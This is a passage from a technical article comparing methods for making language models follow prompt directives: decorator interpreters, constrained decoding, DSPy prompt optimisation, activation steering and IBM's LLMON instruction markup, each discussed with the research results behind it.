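An *interpreter* replaces the decorators in a prompt with other text or a software setting. For example, "+++OutputFormat(format=json)" could become an English sentence that the operator has tested on the model in use, or a setting that enforces JSON. A decorator that turns off reasoning could become "/no_think" on Qwen3, while the closest match on gpt-oss is "Reasoning: low". The decorators never reach the model, so it doesn't matter whether its training data contained any.

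synaptiai's *Prompt Decorators Specification* includes sample code for this. The code searches for three plus signs followed by a name and optional brackets, splits the contents of the brackets at commas and equals signs, and deletes the decorator. It then adds a matching sentence to the system prompt. The same decorator always produces the same sentence, which is a real guarantee, but the sample code mishandles some prompts:

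- "+++Reasoning:v2(depth=comprehensive)" uses the specification's own notation for versions. The search stops at the colon, so the code loses the depth setting and leaves ":v2(depth=comprehensive)" in the prompt.
- A list such as "columns=[name,date]" contains a comma, so the code splits it and discards the second half.
- "Explain what +++Tone(style=formal) means" becomes "Explain what means", although the specification allows decorators only at the start of a prompt or on a new line.

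The code is a sketch that has sentences for only two decorators. On the Rome prompt, it would delete both lines and add only a sentence about reasoning, so the request for JSON would disappear. The specification also has interpreters ignore syntax errors, and it recommends but doesn't require a warning. A user who mistypes a decorator could get an ordinary answer and blame the model.

The specification suggests keeping a table of what each model can do. In its example, GPT-4o supports four output formats and Google's older text-bison supports only JSON, while a model missing from the table is assumed to support nothing. When a model doesn't support a directive, the software can warn the user, approximate the directive or switch to another model. Someone has to keep the table up to date. The specification gives no figures to support its claim that decorators improve content quality. Even a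 perfect interpreter can only give the model a clear request, which the model may still not follow.

### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* restricts the output to a format that the operator defines with a set of rules, called a grammar. Before picking each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

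Suppose a model is about to start its answer to the Rome prompt, and the grammar accepts a JSON object or a JSON list:

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| { | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.857 |
| Sure | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| [ | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.143 |

The software picks one of the two allowed tokens, works out which tokens can follow it, and repeats. The finished output parses as long as the grammar is correct and the model finishes before it reaches its token limit. But the grammar doesn't check accuracy, so an answer that gives the wrong cause for the fall of Rome can also pass.

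Masking can also change which valid answer the model gives, because it checks only the next token. Suppose the model opens with a brace 30% of the time and a square bracket 5% of the time, and each leads to one valid answer, an object or a list. Without masking, the model would write the valid continuation 10% of the time after the brace and 90% of the time after the bracket. It would therefore produce the object 0.30 × 0.1 = 3% of the time and the list 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the time, so 60% of its valid answers would be the list. With masking, 86% of its answers are the object, because the opening token is chosen before the low chance of a valid continuation can affect the choice.

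*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows that answer. This is because masking divides the answer's original probability by the share of probability that the grammar allowed at each step, which is never more than 1. In the example, masking raises the list's chance from 4.5% to 14.3%, which is consistent with the proof. But in the proof, every invalid response counts as wrong. If the list is the correct answer, rerunning the model without masking until a response parses would produce it 60% of the time.

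### Whether format limits harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), a study by Tam and colleagues at the company Appier, started a dispute about how strict output formats affect a model's performance. It compared JSON mode, plain requests for a format, and free answers converted to the format in a second step. Converting afterwards gave almost the same results as answering freely. Strict formats tended to hurt performance on reasoning tasks but could help with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better at a medical diagnosis task in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited its choice of answers.

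Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the study on behalf of .txt, which sells software for structured output. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) summarises the company's argument about Llama 3 8B, which is that the study used poor prompts, made unfair comparisons and misused a language model to extract the answers. It calls this rebuttal very compelling but still concludes that structured outputs can hurt performance.

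*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of masking. Six open-weight models answered maths, science and logic questions in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format, then with masking as well. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from requesting the format, and adding examples and a description of the format to the prompt didn't remove it.

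These averages cover four formats. For maths problems answered in JSON, masking did more damage:

| Model | Free text (%) | Change with JSON requested | Change with JSON also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

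The average loss was 6.6 points from the request and 11.0 with masking, so masking accounted for about two fifths of the total.

However, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when asked for a specific format than when answering in free text. Enforcing JSON barely reduced their performance, but when OpenAI's service enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, its maths accuracy fell by 59.4 points.

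Nguyen and colleagues report a better result for masking, which matched or improved accuracy across their open models when the prompt and format stayed the same. In one test, six Qwen models reasoned freely about joining the last letters of several names, and a second model extracted the answer. Masking the second model's output raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. This test couldn't detect any harm to reasoning, because the reasoning was finished before masking began.

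Differences in scoring may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't extract it, so masking raises scores by fixing the format of answers that would otherwise be marked wrong. Lee and colleagues also look for correct answers in output that doesn't parse. The first method suits an operator whose software would crash on such output, and the second suits one whose users would read it anyway.

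The largest gains Nguyen and colleagues found, up to 17.4%, came from grammars that also included facts about the answer, such as its length or that it must be a whole number. A mistake in such a rule can prevent the model from giving the correct answer. For example, if the answer is 2.5, the model can't give it under a grammar that accepts only whole numbers.

Letting the model reason before it has to follow the format usually reduces the harm. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, its writing score fell by 6.8 points, but it fell by only 0.5 when the model wrote freely first and converted the text in a second call. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do this in a single run, where the model reasons freely until a trigger switches on the grammar. The output was always valid and needed only 5 to 20 extra tokens, but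 the method can fail if the trigger comes too early. For the Rome prompt, a grammar could require a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, though the model would then have to reason inside the JSON.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this matters most for models with under 3 billion parameters, because following a format takes up more of their capacity. It warns mainly about wrong answers in a valid format, which no parser would reject.

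### Prompt optimisers

A *prompt optimiser* searches for wording that works on a particular model. With DSPy, a well-known framework for this, the operator describes the task, supplies examples and chooses a way to score the outputs. The software generates candidate prompts, runs them on the examples and keeps the one with the highest average score:

p* = the prompt p that maximises (1/N) Σᵢ s(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, p)).

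Here f(xᵢ, p) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the correct output, and s is the score. If s measures only accuracy, the search may find a prompt that gives correct answers in the wrong format. To find prompts that the model follows more closely, s also has to measure whether the output follows the instructions, for instance with IFEval's programs.

Testing each of 50 prompts on 200 examples takes 10,000 runs of the model. The results show only which of those prompts scored best on those examples.

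Ruksana, Kurra and Baradwaj (2026), in *Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy-Based Declarative Learning*, compared DSPy's prompts with a baseline, using the same model settings and data for both. These are the scores in their results table:

| Question | Baseline | DSPy |
|---|---|---|
| Are customers happy with the service? | 78.8% | 87.4% |
| What are the billing issues? | 65.3% | 75.9% |
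| Are customers happy with schedules? | 73.1% | 81.6% |

The paper claims improvements of 30% to 45% in factual accuracy, but the gains in this table are only 11% to 16%, even in relative terms. It also doesn't explain how these questions relate to the public benchmarks it lists, or identify the model that produced the scores. The table is weak evidence that optimisation improves accuracy, and it doesn't measure adherence.

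Wording optimised for one model doesn't always work well on another, so an operator who changes models should optimise the prompt again. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations with optimised prompts may hesitate to switch models.

### Activation steering

*Activation steering* changes the network's internal values while it runs, so it requires access to the model itself. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, applied it to instructions in four steps:

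1. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without "ensuring the output is valid JSON".
2. They recorded the network's vector for the last token of each prompt at one layer.
3. They subtracted the vector without the instruction from the one with it, averaged the differences over all pairs, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for the instruction.
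4. While the model answered a new prompt, they added c·u to the vector x at that layer for every token. For format instructions, c = z̄ − x·u, where z̄ is the average of x·u over prompts that contain the instruction.

If x·u is 5 and its average with the instruction in the prompt, z̄, is 12, the software adds 7u to x to raise x·u to 12.

In tests of four small models on IFEval's format instructions, steering raised adherence from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt left out the instruction. When the prompt included it, adherence was already between 60% and 90% without steering, so steering was a poor substitute for writing the instruction down. Adding steering to the written instruction clearly helped two of the four models.

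Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, got better results with one model, Gemma 2 9B. Xie compared the average direction with single features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks internal values into thousands of features, each ideally with one meaning. These are the percentages of responses that followed the instruction, with the best feature shown for each row:

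| Directive | No instruction | Instruction only | Average direction | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | – | – | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| All lower case | 0 | 80.0 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| All capitals | 0 | 70.1 | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| Exactly one sentence | 9.3 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Exactly four sentences | 2.3 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |

Steering replaced the written instruction in the first three rows and was used alongside it in the last two. On letter case, one form of steering or the other beat the written instruction. The effect on length is much less certain. The percentages fit a test of 43 prompts, so a gain from 72.1% to 74.4% is one extra response.

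The JSON score should also be read with caution. Every response steered with the average direction began with the stray word "fastjson", which a JSON parser would reject, so the check was presumably lenient. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (2026), one developer's account of six experiments, reports only 24.4% valid JSON with steering alone, compared with 86.8% for the untouched base model. Single features also failed to make the model include a required word, because the same features were active with and without that instruction.

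Steering can also change how a model reasons. On school maths problems, steering with the average direction raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma 2 9B from 22.4% to 58.7%, mostly by making it begin its answers with "First". Adding "First" to the prompt gave 58.2%, and eight worked examples gave 69.7%.

Strong steering can make a model follow the format but perform worse on the task. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested this on maths problems with format rules. SpotLight, an older method that increases attention to the instruction, raised format adherence from 79.2% to 98.8% but cut the share of correct answers from 82.7% to 38.0%.

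Their own method multiplies the attention keys of the instruction's tokens by a factor above 1. At each step, if the token that steering favours had too low a probability in the original model, the method steers fewer layers or none. It raised the per-prompt score on a reworded IFEval from 73.5% to 78.8%. On the maths test, it gave 99.1% adherence and 86.9% correct answers, but worked examples in the prompt did equally well, with 98.9% and 87.1%, and they also work on hosted models.

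### LLMON

A prompt may contain several instructions, as well as data that looks like instructions. LLMON, a markup language that Hind and colleagues at IBM published in March 2026, uses tags to label each piece of text as an instruction or as data. Tags can also give the text a name, and an "exec" tag marks the instruction to carry out. In one example, the prompt contains separate instructions to list five fruits, add 12 and 8, and write a haiku, and the exec tag marks the addition. Six special tokens mark the tags.

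Hind and colleagues converted public instruction data into this markup and added examples with unselected instructions and unrelated data. They fine-tuned two base models with about 3 billion parameters on these 3.4 million examples. They also trained the models on the original data with an ordinary chat template. The Distractor test has 100 prompts that each contain several instructions, and a judge model checks whether the response carries out the selected one.

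| Model | Training | Distractor | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro | None | 4.4 | 38.8 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | Chat template | 0.0 | 72.1 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | LLMON | 84.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat template | 0.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LLMON | 83.4 | 72.0 |

LLMON training lowered IFEval scores by two to four points. Its very large gain on the Distractor test mostly shows that a model can learn a new notation from millions of examples, because the models trained with a chat template had never seen an exec tag.

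A second experiment is more informative because it used instruction-tuned models with no LLMON training. Software read the tags and blocked attention to the unselected instructions, which raised three models' Distractor scores from 40.8–43.2% to 69.0–72.4%. The models still failed about 30% of the time, possibly because other tokens in the prompt had already picked up information from the blocked instructions. Hind and colleagues present the markup as a defence against prompt injection but didn't test it against attacks.

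### Which directives each method can enforce

LLMON can help a model find the right instruction, whatever that instruction asks for, but it doesn't make the model better at carrying it out. The effects of the other four methods depend on the directive:

| Directive | Interpreter | Constrained decoding | Prompt optimiser | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, such as JSON | Delivers the request and can switch on constrained decoding | Enforces valid form if the output finishes, but not correct content | Can improve adherence if the score checks the format, with no guarantee | Works well for letter case, but results for JSON conflict |
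| Length | Delivers the limit, but can't make the model keep to it | Can enforce a limit written into the grammar, but may cut a thought short | Can improve adherence if the score counts words | Small, uncertain gains on sentence counts |
| Tone | Delivers a tested request | Can ban particular words, but can't enforce a tone | Depends on how well a judge recognises the tone | Can shift style, but can't guarantee a tone |
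| Reasoning style | Can use a switch the model has learned, such as "/no_think" | Can require a reasoning field before the answer, but not sound reasoning | Can find wording that prompts more useful reasoning | Can prompt step-by-step reasoning, but worked examples did better |
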